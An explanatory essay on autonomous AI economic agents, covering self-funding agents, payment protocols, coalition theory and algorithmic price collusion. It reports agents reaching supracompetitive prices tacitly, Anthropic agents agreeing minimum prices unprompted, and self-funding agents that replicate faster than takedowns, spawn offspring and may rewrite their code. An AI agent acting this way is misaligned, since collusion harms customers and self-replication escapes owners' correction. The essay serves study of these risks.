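# Cooperation, mutual financing and collusion among autonomous economic agents

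## What autonomous economic agents are and where their goals come from

An autonomous economic agent is an AI system that can earn, spend, contract or set prices without a person approving each step. Most current agents connect a large language model, a program that produces text and commands, to a browser, a payment account and other software. The agent acts on behalf of a person or organisation, called the principal. Economists have long studied what goes wrong when a principal delegates to a human broker or manager, and much of that work also applies to AI agents. They know far less about agents that deal mainly with one another. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that researchers have few tests of how AI agents behave in groups, and that slight differences from human behaviour can grow once many agents respond to each other.

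In *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, Gong (2026) counts a system as an autonomous economic agent if it can start, or materially shape, a transaction under delegated authority, regardless of its intelligence. A simple script that controls a wallet may therefore qualify, while a fluent customer-service bot that cannot create an obligation does not. Gong also distinguishes the software that carries out the action from the legal principal, who is still a human or an institution and is responsible for the result.

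### Three degrees of independence

Three agents, A, B and C, sell the same lemonade on one street. A works for a student. If A only proposes a price each morning for the student to confirm, it is a tool and falls short of the definition. If the student puts $200 in a wallet and lets A buy lemons and change prices through the day, A is a delegate with a budget. It stops when the money runs out or the student closes the account. A would be most autonomous if it paid its own running costs, covering the stall fee and its computing from sales. The student would then not have to pay anything or check on it.

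Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, write the condition for self-funding as an inequality. Over a chosen period, such as a week, expected revenue must at least match operating cost:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

The terms on the right are the costs of running the model, of outside tools, of rented servers and storage, of transaction fees, and of failed attempts. An agent that meets the condition can still be easy to stop, because its host can switch it off whatever its balance. Qu and colleagues therefore describe two further levels. At the first, an agent can copy itself to new servers faster than others take the copies down. At the second, it can also revise its own code and strategy as markets and platform rules change.

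### What exists in 2026

Some AI agents already manage money on someone else's behalf. In 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and the testing company Andon Labs let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose the stock and set the prices while people filled the shelves, and the shop lost money. Agents more often buy things than sell them. Grigera Naón (2026), in *AI agents are on a shopping spree*, describes the usual arrangement, in which a developer loads a wallet with stablecoins (digital tokens pegged to the dollar) and the agent pays for live data, code checks or a stronger model's help as it works.

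Card networks are poorly suited to such purchases. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) puts the payment company Stripe's standard US online rate at 2.9% plus 30 cents, which is more than the price of a ten-cent purchase. The most widely deployed alternative is x402, a protocol that the crypto exchange Coinbase introduced in May 2025. An agent requests a paid resource from a web server, and the server responds with its terms and a long-neglected web code, 402 "Payment Required". The agent signs a payment authorisation. An intermediary called a facilitator submits the authorisation to a blockchain and pays the network fee, and the server releases the resource.

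Grigera Naón reports that the analytics firm Chainalysis counted more than 138 million x402 payments on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase incubated, up from about 1,500 in mid-2025. Over 87% were for less than ten cents. But a count of payments shows little about who buys from whom. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) identified 136.7 million x402 payments on Base between September 2025 and June 2026, worth $44.1 million. In 21% of them, a wallet paid itself or the money moved in a closed loop. A further 64% stayed inside a cluster of linked wallets. Payments inside a cluster are not evidence of independent buyers, though they need not be fraudulent, since a company that holds wallets for many customers' agents could leave the same trace.

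Ling and colleagues put the value of independent trade between $187,861, the amount that demonstrably reached a service they could name, and $20.3 million, the amount they could not show to be manufactured. Even the upper figure is small for a supposed economy. There also seem to be few sellers. The 25,163 listings in Coinbase's catalogue led to just 811 distinct recipients, of which 249 had ever earned at least $10. The payment rail works, but we can learn little from its traffic so far about how agents behave as competitors.

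Agents that trade with strangers also need a way to identify them. ERC-8004, a proposed standard that went live on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026, provides public registries for this. One gives each agent an identity and a link to a file describing its services, a second collects ratings from clients, and the design includes a third for independent checks of an agent's work. For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) gathered the identity and rating records from three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. They found more than 170,000 registrations, but only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid file with at least one service address. The registry for independent checks had no confirmed deployment.

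The ratings are worse, because although an agent's registered controllers may not rate it, a rating costs a few cents at most and one person can open many wallets. Xiong and colleagues flagged between 59% and 91% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, as wallets acting in coordination while posing as separate clients. As *AgentValve* (2026) summarises their results, more than 98% of ratings have neither proof of payment nor a link to a task, and a single top rating lifts the typical rated agent past a trust threshold of 90 out of 100. Such a score therefore gives an agent very little evidence for choosing a partner or a borrower.

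Other claims about these agents are closer to announcements. *AI agents are shopping like never before* (Roberts, 2026), which covers Mastercard's "Pay for Machines", reports that the company's head of product regards personal agents such as Meta's Muse as a turning point, but Mastercard is a seller in this market. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) proposes a five-layer architecture in which agents own assets and deal with humans as economic peers. There is partial evidence that agents can support themselves. Qu and colleagues cite agents that completed freelance projects, and one that earned about $200 in a week by publishing over 2,000 blog posts. They also caution that most benchmarks set an agent one isolated task at a time. When they wrote in March 2026, no agent had been shown to support itself for long in an open market, where it would face platforms that ban bots and people who try to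 trick it out of its funds.

### Four ways to inherit a goal

Xu observes that machines lack intrinsic motivation, so someone must specify their goals. An inherited objective is a goal that an agent received from a user, founder, deceased owner or parent agent and keeps pursuing. How an agent received its goal determines who, if anyone, can later correct it.

An agent's goal most often comes from a user's instruction. Hadfield and Koh quote a well-known example, a request to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months, which names a sum but leaves the means open. They compare this to an incomplete contract, since a developer cannot write a complete reward for an AI system, just as an employer cannot write down in advance what an employee should do in every case. Training adds further uncertainty, so an agent may optimise well while nobody is sure what it is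 optimising. The student who tells A to "earn as much as you can" has not considered whether A may agree on a price with B, but can settle the matter with a second instruction while still around and paying attention.

A founder's charter covers an organisation instead of a task. Benedict (2025), in *What if Organizations Ran Themselves?*, imagines organisations that AI runs without human instruction after humans start them. In his scenario, a network of trading agents with the mission of maximising return on investment owns significant stakes in a dozen firms by noon of its first day. Benedict presents this as a possibility and says that organisations capable of it do not yet exist. If B works under such a charter, anyone who wants to change B's goal has to use the charter's amendment procedure, and the founder may not have included one.

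Qu and colleagues note that a self-funding agent may carry on after its operator loses interest or disappears. A delegate on a fixed budget eventually runs out of money, but an agent that earns enough to cover its expenses does not. If the student died or abandoned it, A could go on selling lemonade under an instruction that was typed in an afternoon and never meant to be permanent, with nobody left who could change it. This is why agents that outlive their owners figure in the worry about permanent concentrations of wealth.

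Finally, an agent can write instructions for other agents. Conway Research's open-source project *Automaton* is designed to let agents do this. When first started, an automaton generates a wallet and begins to carry out a "genesis prompt", its creator's initial instruction. How it runs then depends on its credit balance. With ample credit, it uses a leading model. As the balance falls, it switches to a cheaper model and sheds tasks. In the "critical" tier it conserves its remaining credit and looks for revenue, and at zero it stops. A successful automaton can set up a new server environment, fund a child's wallet, write the child's genesis prompt and let it run. Conway Research advertises Automaton as an AI that can earn its own existence, but the project description gives no figures for what any automaton has earned.

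A parent automaton writes its child's genesis prompt and passes on a constitution of three ranked laws unchanged. The first law forbids harming humans, including financially, and takes priority over the agent's survival. The second requires the agent to earn its living through honest work that others voluntarily pay for. Under the third, the agent must not deceive, but it should guard its strategy and owes strangers no obedience. The creator keeps the right to audit the agent.

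Suppose C is a child automaton, and A proposes that they charge the same price for lemonade. None of the three laws mentions rivals or prices, so C's model would have to work out whether more expensive lemonade counts as financial harm to a human, while its own balance depended on the answer. COAI Research's *Position*, a critique of the project, argues that a written constitution does not show that the system follows it under pressure, and that words such as "harm" and "genuine value" leave room for self-serving readings. It adds that the code protecting the constitution belongs to a program that can rewrite most of its other code. Conway Research's own wording gives the objection some support, because it describes an automaton in the critical tier as "Seeking any path to revenue", while the constitution permits only honest work. However, COAI Research thinks current versions are probably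 too weak to do serious harm. Its argument is a reason to test an automaton in the critical tier, but COAI Research reports no such test.

Who holds an agent's money matters as much as who writes its prompt. Qu and colleagues distinguish three arrangements for an agent's offspring: each keeps its own wallet, all share one, or each pays a kind of tax to the developer once its balance passes a threshold. They expect the shared and taxed versions to appear earlier, since developers profit from them. Automaton's offspring have their own wallets. If A, B and C shared a single wallet, they would be one seller with three stalls, although a passer-by would see three competitors.

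### Cooperation and collusion on one street

A numerical example illustrates economists' terms for joint action. Suppose each cup costs $1 to make, and at a price of p dollars customers buy 60 × (5 − p) cups a day from whichever stall is cheapest. If each agent tries to undercut the others, the price falls towards $1, the competitive price, at which customers buy 240 cups and no stall makes a profit. A single owner of all three stalls would charge $3, the monopoly price, and sell 120 cups for a profit of $240. Economists call any price above the competitive one supracompetitive.

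On a single day, the three agents could not sustain a price of $3 that earns them $80 each, because A could drop to $2.90, win the whole street, sell 126 cups and earn about $239. All three charging $3 is therefore not a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices in which no participant can gain by changing only its own. All three charging $1 is a Nash equilibrium, because a stall that charges more sells nothing and one that charges less loses money. In a repeated game, where the agents meet every day, A's cut to $2.90 may bring B and C down to $1 the next day, so A has to weigh one good day against many bad ones. The discount factor, written δ, is the weight, between 0 and 1, that A gives to the next period's profit relative to this period's. If δ is high enough, the $3 price can hold.

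Agents often cooperate on things other than price. Suppose A, B and C each pay $30 for lemon delivery, and one van could serve all three for $45. If they share the van and split the $45 saving, they form a coalition, a group of agents that act together and divide the result. If C's cooler breaks and A and B supply ice for a week because they expect the same later, that is mutual aid, help in bad times in the expectation of similar help. Neither arrangement costs customers anything. In collusion, parties that are meant to compete coordinate to benefit themselves at the expense of others. When the three agents raise their price from $1 to $3, the $240 comes from the buyers, and 120 cups that would have sold at $1 go unsold.

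Collusion is explicit if the agents reach it by stated agreement, for instance when A messages B and C to propose a price of $3. It is tacit if they reach it by watching and responding to one another's moves, for instance when A raises its price, B and C follow, and each learns that the others match any cut. Correlated behaviour looks the same to an outside observer, but it occurs when separate agents make similar choices because they share a model, prompt or tool. If A, B and C run on the same model, all three may raise their prices on a hot day without any contact or any response to one another.

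Agents need to trust each other to share a van or hold a price. A commitment is a promise that its maker cannot profitably break, because of collateral, reputation, code or law. Xu describes a form in which a hiring agent deposits its payment in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that releases the money once the other agent proves it has done the work. A could deposit its share of the delivery cost this way, or deposit $500 that it would forfeit if it ever sold below $3. Hadfield and Koh note that agents might also read each other's source code before they act, and that a principal can choose an AI agent's preferences far more freely than a human delegate's. A principal might pick an agent that cares little about reaching a deal, because such an agent bargains harder, but if every principal does this, deals that would have helped everyone may fail.

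People expect very different things from the same street. Some expect cooperation to benefit everyone, with agents mostly sharing vans and ice and customers gaining from lower costs. Others expect agents told to maximise profit to end up charging $3, whether or not they exchange messages. Those who think agent cartels are fragile reply that the lure of $239 today, or a fourth stall tomorrow, will break the arrangement. The most pessimistic are concerned with ownership more than prices, and expect coalitions of agents to accumulate wealth permanently under goals that nobody can revise. Evidence can help decide between these views because they differ on testable questions: whether current agents form cartels unprompted, whether agents can lend to and insure one another without a court to enforce the agreements, whether an agent keeps to its given goal when abandoning it would make more money,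 whether cross-holdings (stakes that one competitor owns in another) and similar ties concentrate a market, and whether law and market design can let agents share vans but stop them from fixing prices.

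## The case that cooperation among agents makes everyone better off

Sharing a delivery van saves the three lemonade stalls $45, but somebody has to find out that all three buy from the same depot, negotiate a route and a split of the bill, and check that everyone pays. The student might give up an evening for A's $15 share of the saving, but nobody would do so for 15 cents, so many small but worthwhile deals never happen. Optimists expect AI agents to do this work for almost nothing. They also expect most of the new deals to benefit everyone who takes part, because a competent agent turns down any deal that leaves its principal worse off.

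### From Coase to AI agents

In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist when markets can coordinate people through prices. Part of his answer, as *The Agentic Economy* (2026) summarises it, was that using prices is itself costly. A shop that employs a driver, for example, does not have to haggle over every trip. The costs of finding a partner and enforcing a deal are known as transaction costs. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) observe that AI agents may come to learn prices, negotiate terms, write contracts and check compliance very cheaply. They expect this to change what firms make themselves and what they buy. It is less clear whether firms would make more or buy more, because agents may also make it cheaper to coordinate inside a firm. Hadfield and Koh note that this would remove one of the limits on how large firms grow.

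Coase argued in 1960 that when one neighbour harms another, they can bargain their way to the better outcome whoever has the legal right, provided bargaining costs little enough. Suppose A's noisy generator costs the café next door $20 a day in lost custom, and a quiet one would cost A an extra $12. If the café has a legal right to quiet, A buys the quiet generator, since $12 is less than the $20 A would owe in compensation. If A has a right to make noise, the café can pay A something between $12 and $20 to switch. The street ends up quiet in both cases, and the legal right affects only who pays. But the second deal is worth just $8 a day to the two of them together, so if arranging it costs more than that, the noise continues. An agent that could arrange the deal for a few cents would make it worthwhile.

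This result is known as the Coase theorem. *Applications of the Coase Theorem* (2020) lists its formal conditions as the parties knowing each other's preferences, maximising their own benefit, behaving the same whether or not they hold the right, and bargaining for free. AI agents help most directly with the last condition. But A can still claim that the quiet generator costs $19, and the café can still refuse to deal. *Learning to Mitigate Externalities* (2024) recounts earlier research that traces failures of the theorem largely to hidden information and strategic behaviour, and easier communication does not remove either problem.

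Even so, a large fall in one cost could matter a great deal. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to take on tasks that people would never have attempted, because an agent can fail repeatedly at little expense. Standard bargaining theories assume that people are impatient, but an agent is limited mainly by computing rather than time, so it can hold many negotiations at once and start them early. In their example, an agent begins negotiating in January 2026 for a rental in the summer of 2027.

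Cheap agents could also make better market rules practical. In the deferred acceptance procedure, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962, applicants propose to employers in order of preference. Each employer provisionally keeps the best applicant so far and rejects the others, who propose to the next employer on their lists. When the proposals stop, no applicant and employer would both prefer each other to their matches. Few job sites use the procedure, because people would have to rank far more options than they can consider. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that an agent could work out the ranking from what its user says and does.

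Copyright shows what such bargains might look like. In *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance*, Jurcys and Fenwick (2026) count about 280 licensing deals between rights holders and AI companies by April 2026, including one with the publisher News Corp reportedly worth over $250 million. Deals like these take too long to negotiate to be worthwhile for one photographer's pictures. Jurcys and Fenwick propose that creators' agents bargain with users' agents over access, credit and payment, which could bring individual creators into a market that now mostly serves large publishers.

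Agents may also bargain over more than money. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) points out that splitting a dollar is zero-sum, but bargaining over several resources lets both sides gain. If A has ice and needs cups while B has cups and needs ice, a swap helps both. The paper introduces CT-Bench, which tests whether self-interested language-model agents find such deals and can commit to them by contract.

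Programs can cooperate in ways that are hardly available to people. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Hadfield and Koh cite a 2004 result by Moshe Tennenholtz on players that are programs and can read each other's code. A program might cooperate if the other program is identical to it and defect otherwise. If both players submit this program, they cooperate even in a single round, and neither gains by submitting a different one, because the other's program would then defect. The result is a proof about idealised programs, and it applies to harmful cooperation as well as useful cooperation. A, B and C could use the same kind of program to hold lemonade at $3 for a single day, whatever their discount factor.

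The optimistic case has several weak points, most of them raised by its own proponents. Shahidi and colleagues recall that many economists expected the internet to eliminate price differences between sellers, which largely did not happen. They also warn of congestion, since employers would find it harder to choose if every applicant's agent sent each of them a tailored letter. Agents may also misjudge what their principals want. Hadfield and Koh describe a 2025 model by Liang in which AI copies of people search an unlimited pool of other copies for a good match. When a match depends on enough characteristics, even small errors in the copies leave people worse off than if they had met just two others in person.

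### Dividing the gains

A profitable deal still leaves the partners to settle who gets what. Coalition theory starts with what each possible group could earn without outside help, and economists write v(S) for the value of a group S. Suppose A now owns a dataset, and B and C each own enough computing power to process it. A earns 100 with either or both of them, and any other group earns nothing:

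v(AB) = v(AC) = v(ABC) = 100

v(A) = v(B) = v(C) = v(BC) = 0

The core is the set of divisions under which no subgroup could gain by leaving. Let a, b and c be the shares of A, B and C, which add up to 100. A and B can earn 100 by themselves, so they will leave unless a + b is at least 100, which requires c to be 0. A and C can do the same, so b must also be 0. The only division in the core gives A all 100. B and C get nothing because they can undercut each other. If B asks for 10, C can offer to do the job for 5, and the bidding ends at zero.

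The Shapley value divides the total by contribution instead. Imagine that the agents join one at a time, and credit each with the value it adds on arrival. Its Shapley value is the average of that credit over all possible orders:

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| B, A, C | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 100 | 0 | 0 |
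| C, A, B | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 66.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 |

Many people would find this division fairer than the core's, but it is unstable because A and B together receive 83.3 and could get 100 by dropping C.

If B and C agree to bargain as one, only two parties are left. Whichever joins second adds the whole 100, so the Shapley value gives 50 to A and 50 to the alliance, or 25 each to B and C. The core no longer determines a single split, because neither side can earn anything alone and any split of the 100 is therefore stable.

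B and C see this as a fair alliance because it stops A from playing them off against each other. It may also keep the project going. If each had to spend 10 to keep its computers running, the zero payments in the core would drive both out, and A's data would earn nothing. A sees the same agreement as a sellers' cartel, since two suppliers that should compete for its business have agreed not to. The alliance adds nothing to the 100, so whatever B and C gain comes out of A's share. A loses 16.7 by the Shapley measure, or 50 if competition had previously pushed B and C's pay to zero.

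Sharing the van is different because it creates a new saving at nobody's expense. If any two stalls could also hire the van for $45, a pair would save $15 and all three together would save $45. The Shapley value gives each stall $15, so every pair already receives $30, more than the $15 it could save alone, and has no reason to leave. The division is fair and stable. The optimistic view is strongest for coalitions like this and much weaker when the members gain only by bargaining harder against someone else.

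### Coalitions of language models

Running a coalition also takes effort, since members have to read each other's messages and reconcile their work. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) represents this effort as a coordination cost in a hedonic game, a model in which each agent cares only about who is in its own group. Each agent has scores between 0 and 1 for several skills. A group's score for each skill is the highest among its members, and the group's value is the average of these scores minus a coordination cost of 0.15 × k^1.3, where k is the number of members. The members share the value equally.

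In their three-agent example, a pair is worth 0.21 and the full group 0.07, although the full group has the widest range of skills. Even pairing leaves an agent worse off than working alone, which by the same formula earns it about 0.3, roughly three times a member's share of the pair.

Guo and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the agents can reach a Nash-stable arrangement, in which no single agent would rather join another group or work alone. One condition is that agents reliably notice small differences in value, and the models they tested do not. They therefore prove a weaker result, a lower bound on the probability of stability that rises with how consistently the agents answer the same question. The bound is about 35% for their experiment, but one of its terms was estimated from that experiment, so the bound was not an independent prediction.

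They then tested six agents built on real models, two each from GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3. Over 2,400 episodes, the agents sorted themselves into groups to answer questions on mathematics, facts and logic. With an ordinary prompt, they reached a stable arrangement 41.8% of the time. A prompt that guided them through skills, overlaps and the effort of coordinating raised this to 73.2%. Teams from mixed model families answered more accurately (0.81) than teams from a single family (0.68 to 0.76), which supports the idea that different agents can help one another.

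The stability figure is weak evidence of mutual benefit, because Guo and colleagues judged an arrangement stable by asking the agents whether they wanted to move. Under the formula, each of the six would get more than 0.5 alone and at most about 0.32 in any group, so all of them should have worked alone. Agents that want to stay in a group are therefore not necessarily better off there, at least by the measure their designers chose. All the models also date from 2024.

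*Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (Eslami, 2026) tests a related approach in which a central program picks the team, adding an agent only if the value it brings exceeds the cost of running it. In a simulation with eight artificial agents and no language models, this rule used about two agents per task and achieved 99.5% of the best possible result, compared with 38.8% when all eight were used. The rule's score fell as low as 66% when the program's estimates were noisy or when skills were worth more in combination. Eslami also proves performance guarantees for related procedures but states that they do not cover this rule.

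*Shapley-Coop* (Hua, Chen and colleagues, 2025) has agents negotiate their own payments. Its simplest test is an escape room in which one agent must pull a lever, at a cost of 1, so that the other can leave and collect 10. Without a payment, neither agent wants to pull the lever. The pair can gain 9 in total, which the Shapley value splits into 4.5 each, so the agent that escapes should pay the other 5.5. Agents running on the model DeepSeek-V3 failed consistently without negotiation and succeeded only sometimes with plain negotiation. Prompting them to consider who helps whom produced cooperation, but the agent that secured agreement first could take an unfair share. Adding a round of payments after the task brought the split close to the Shapley value.

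Hua and colleagues offer experiments but no proofs, and their results become less tidy as the work gets more realistic. In a simulated software company, they compared each role's pay with a range based on its measured output. For a simple health calculator, the chief technology officer received 25% of the reward against a range of 5% to 11.7%, while the programmer received 25% against a range of 31% to 47%. Their printed formula for the final payments also has a problem. It uses only what the full group would lose without an agent, instead of what that agent adds to each possible group, so averaging over the groups changes nothing. In the data and computing example, the formula would give 100 to A and nothing to B and C, which is the core allocation rather than the Shapley value.

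### Anthropic's tests of working together

Newer models have worked together on harder tasks. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes an experiment in which 45 agents used a shared forum to look for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. The agents reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were real and new. Running on Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model processes), or about ten per million tokens. Agents that worked independently found 21 using 6.5 million tokens, or about three per million.

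However, the independent agents had to search the core code of each project, while the group could look anywhere, and about half of the group's flaws lay outside the core. Within the core, Anthropic judges the two methods comparable in tokens per flaw. The two methods found only 12 of the same flaws, so running both finds more than running either alone. The agents in the group built tools and specialised, and Anthropic predicts that this will eventually beat uncoordinated search. But the comparison did not include agents that could search anywhere without talking to each other, so it cannot separate the benefit of cooperating from the benefit of choosing where to look.

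Finding flaws is also an easy job to share, because one agent's miss does not spoil another's work. Anthropic's other test asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build an online fantasy game in 12 hours, and all the games were bad. The test measured how many proposed code changes were merged into the shared program and how much the agents worked on each other's files. With 80 agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed 876 changes and Opus 4.6 proposed 980, but they completed few of them. The later Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both worked on each other's files and merged their changes. It made little difference whether the prompt assigned roles, appointed a chief executive or left the agents to form teams.

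Anthropic also tested whether agents can pool what they know, which any joint bargain requires. Groups of four agents chose between two options, with the decisive facts split among them. An agent with all the facts nearly always chose correctly. Groups running on the model Mythos 5 did so about 85% of the time, and groups on other models between 17% and 36%. When agents shared a job queue without a way to coordinate, they flooded it with requests. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests for 117 accepted jobs, the congestion that Shahidi and colleagues feared.

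Newer models are better at cooperating, though the improvement is uneven. These tests measure how well agents work together, not whether anyone else benefits. When Anthropic placed agents in a pricing game, they agreed on minimum prices without any practice.

### The people outside the bargain

The most serious objection to the optimistic view starts from the fact that a coalition's value, v(S), counts only what its members receive. When the three stalls fix their price at $3, customers lose $360 a day, of which $240 goes to the stalls and $120 is the benefit they would have had from cups they no longer buy. The stalls are better off, but the street as a whole is $120 a day poorer. Lower bargaining costs make this deal easier to reach, just as they do with the van.

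Giving the outsiders agents of their own may not be enough. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models firms that replace workers who are also their customers. Suppose there are ten firms, and each automated job saves its firm $6 but removes $10 of spending, a loss the ten share equally. A firm that automates a job saves $6 and loses only $1, so it automates regardless of what the others do. When all ten automate one job each, every firm saves $6 and loses $10. If workers' agents win severance pay, the workers' employer automates less, but the deal doesn't cover the losses it imposes on the other nine firms. An agreement among some of the firms also reduces the excess automation only partly, and an unenforceable promise changes nothing. In the model, only a tax on automation eliminates the excess. That conclusion depends on displaced workers earning less afterwards, since if they moved to better-paid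 jobs, firms would automate too little.

Defenders of the optimistic view can reply that outsiders are left out mainly because including them has been too hard. On the lemonade street, customers stand to lose $360 and the stalls to gain $240, so customers' agents could jointly offer the stalls $300 to keep the price at $1, and everyone would be better off than at $3. Software might be able to organise hundreds of customers over a few dollars each, which was never practical for people. Each customer would still prefer to let the others pay, though, and the stalls would learn that threatening to fix prices is profitable. A rule against price-fixing gives customers the same $1 price without a payment to the stalls. Such a rule is compatible with Coase's argument, in which the law decides who holds the right before any bargaining begins.

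The more careful proponents therefore also call for rules. Shahidi and colleagues point to a service from the web company Cloudflare that lets website owners charge AI agents for visits, so that whoever causes the extra traffic pays for it. Jurcys and Fenwick list collusion, conflict and failed coordination as market failures to expect when agents license creative work. They want legal duties, technical monitoring and an institution that supervises the whole market, so that someone can step in before the harm spreads.

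## The case that profit-seeking agents will collude

People who expect profit-seeking agents to collude doubt that price-fixing requires an agreement that somebody can find and punish. They think A, B and C can arrive at $3 and stay there without exchanging a message, because each earns more that way and software is unusually good at the things that keep a price up. If they are right, a ban on price-fixing may not protect the lemonade customers.

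### When a high price holds without a contract

At $3 each stall earns $80 a day, and A could take almost the whole $240 for one day by undercutting. Suppose B and C would then charge $1 from then on, leaving no profit for anyone. Earning $80 every day is worth 80 + 80δ + 80δ² + …, which adds up to 80/(1 − δ). A therefore keeps its price at $3 if 80/(1 − δ) is at least 240, which requires δ to be at least 2/3.

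The same reasoning works for any number of equal sellers. Write Π for the monopoly profit and n for the number of sellers. Each seller compares its share forever with the whole profit once:

(Π/n) / (1 − δ) ≥ Π, and therefore δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

Two sellers need a δ of at least 0.5, three need 0.67 and eight need 0.875. More sellers make the price harder to sustain because each has a smaller share to lose but can earn the same amount by cheating.

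If the rivals take k periods to notice and respond, the cheater collects Π in each of them, for a total of Π(1 − δ^k)/(1 − δ). The condition then becomes:

δ^k ≥ 1 − 1/n

| Sellers | Lowest δ if rivals respond after 1 period | After 5 periods | After 10 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 8 | 0.875 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Interest alone rarely makes a seller too impatient to collude. At 10% a year, three sellers could take four years to respond and still satisfy the condition. But δ also has to reflect the chance that the business ends. If there is a 20% chance each day that the city clears the street of stalls, the daily δ is about 0.8. Three stalls can then hold the price at $3 if they respond the next day, but not if they take two days, because 0.8² is 0.64.

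If the stalls check prices every minute, the same 20% daily risk gives a δ of about 0.99985 per minute, which would satisfy the condition for more than 6,000 sellers. A cartel that large is unlikely, and the formula leaves out new entrants, secret discounts and disagreements over the price. But the calculation shows that impatience no longer limits the cartel. As Clark and Ershov (2023) explain in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, fast reactions leave a cheater very little time to benefit from the extra sales.

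Rivals also have to see the price cut, and many markets now make this easy. Clark and Ershov note that Germany, France and Spain have price-disclosure policies for petrol. Pricing software can use the disclosed prices to monitor every competitor and as training data. Sellers on Amazon can retrieve current and past prices with a simple query.

When the condition holds, a high price can last, but agents won't necessarily reach one. Π cancels out of the inequality, so a δ that supports $3 also supports $2 or $1.50, and charging $1 every day remains an equilibrium. People usually settle on one of these prices by talking. The case for tacit collusion therefore depends on whether agents can reach a high price without talking, and researchers have described three ways they might.

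### Sellers that learn to punish and forgive

The best-known demonstration is by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Earlier simulations had already produced high prices, but Calvano and colleagues also examined the strategies behind them. Their sellers used Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. Each seller keeps a table with a row for every pair of prices that the two sellers might have charged last period and a column for every price it could charge now. A cell holds an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total discounted profit from choosing price a in situation s. After each period the seller updates the cell it has just used:

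new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [profit + δ × best Q in the next situation]

The learning rate α sets how much weight the latest result gets. At first the sellers choose prices at random to try everything. Over time they experiment less and pick the price with the highest estimate more often. They have no information about demand, cannot send messages, and are not instructed to cooperate.

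In the main experiment, two identical sellers with a δ of 0.95 chose among 15 prices, from slightly below the competitive level to slightly above the monopoly level. That gives a table of 3,375 cells. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each setting and treated a session as finished when neither seller's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods. They measured the outcome as a profit gain:

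Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A Δ of 0 means full competition and a Δ of 1 means perfect collusion. Across a wide range of learning settings, the sellers ended up with a Δ between 0.7 and 0.9.

High profits could still have come from bad learning, so Calvano and colleagues forced one trained seller to cut its price for a single period. When both sellers had been charging 1.78, the other dropped its price to about 1.54, whatever the size of the cut. The two then raised their prices step by step, and the price war usually ended after five to seven periods. The seller forced to cut its price typically lost 3% to 4% of its discounted profit, and the cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

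The sellers never learned the permanent price war that the formula above assumes. Calvano and colleagues explain that each seller still experiments now and then, so permanently punishing every price cut would soon leave both stuck at low prices. Sellers do better if they return to the high price after a short war. This also makes the collusion more robust than the textbook version, since an accidental price cut doesn't end it.

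Two further tests suggest that the sellers were responding to incentives. When δ was only 0.35, too low for permanent punishment to support the monopoly price in this model, Δ fell to 16%. Sellers without memory, which cannot punish, also made only modest gains. Some of the remaining gain came from the list of allowed prices, which could by itself produce a Δ of nearly 12%.

Adding sellers weakened the collusion without ending it. Δ was 85% with two sellers, 64% with three and 56% with four. Part of the fall seems to occur because learning gets harder, as the table grows to more than 750,000 cells with four sellers. When Calvano and colleagues let three sellers experiment more, Δ rose to nearly 75%. Collusion weakened most when a competitor entered and left at random. Δ then dropped below 60%, punishments were mild, and cheating was profitable in a sizable share of cases.

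The main weakness of this evidence is that the software learns slowly. With mid-range learning settings, a session took 850,000 periods on average, or about 97 years at one price change an hour. Calvano and colleagues respond that profits start to rise much earlier and that firms can train software before they use it. However, when they matched trained sellers with new partners, Δ fell from 85% to about 20%, so most of what a seller had learned applied only to its old rival. The new pairs recovered almost to the old level in less than a tenth of the original training time.

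Later researchers have replicated and extended the result, some with faster learning methods. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) replaces Q-learning with soft actor-critic algorithms, a more advanced method, because a million periods of learning is unrealistic in a market where prices change hourly. Other economists question how much of the collusion comes from Q-learning itself. In *AI and collusion*, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA, 2026) takes the risk seriously but finds no overall consensus in the research.

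### High prices by mistake

Agents may also charge high prices because they have wrongly learned that low prices are unprofitable. Suppose A tries $2 on three days when it happens to rain, and sells almost nothing. If A then drops $2 from its options, it will never find out that $2 would attract every customer on the street on a dry day. If B and C have had similar luck, all three may stay at $3 without the threat of a price war to keep them there.

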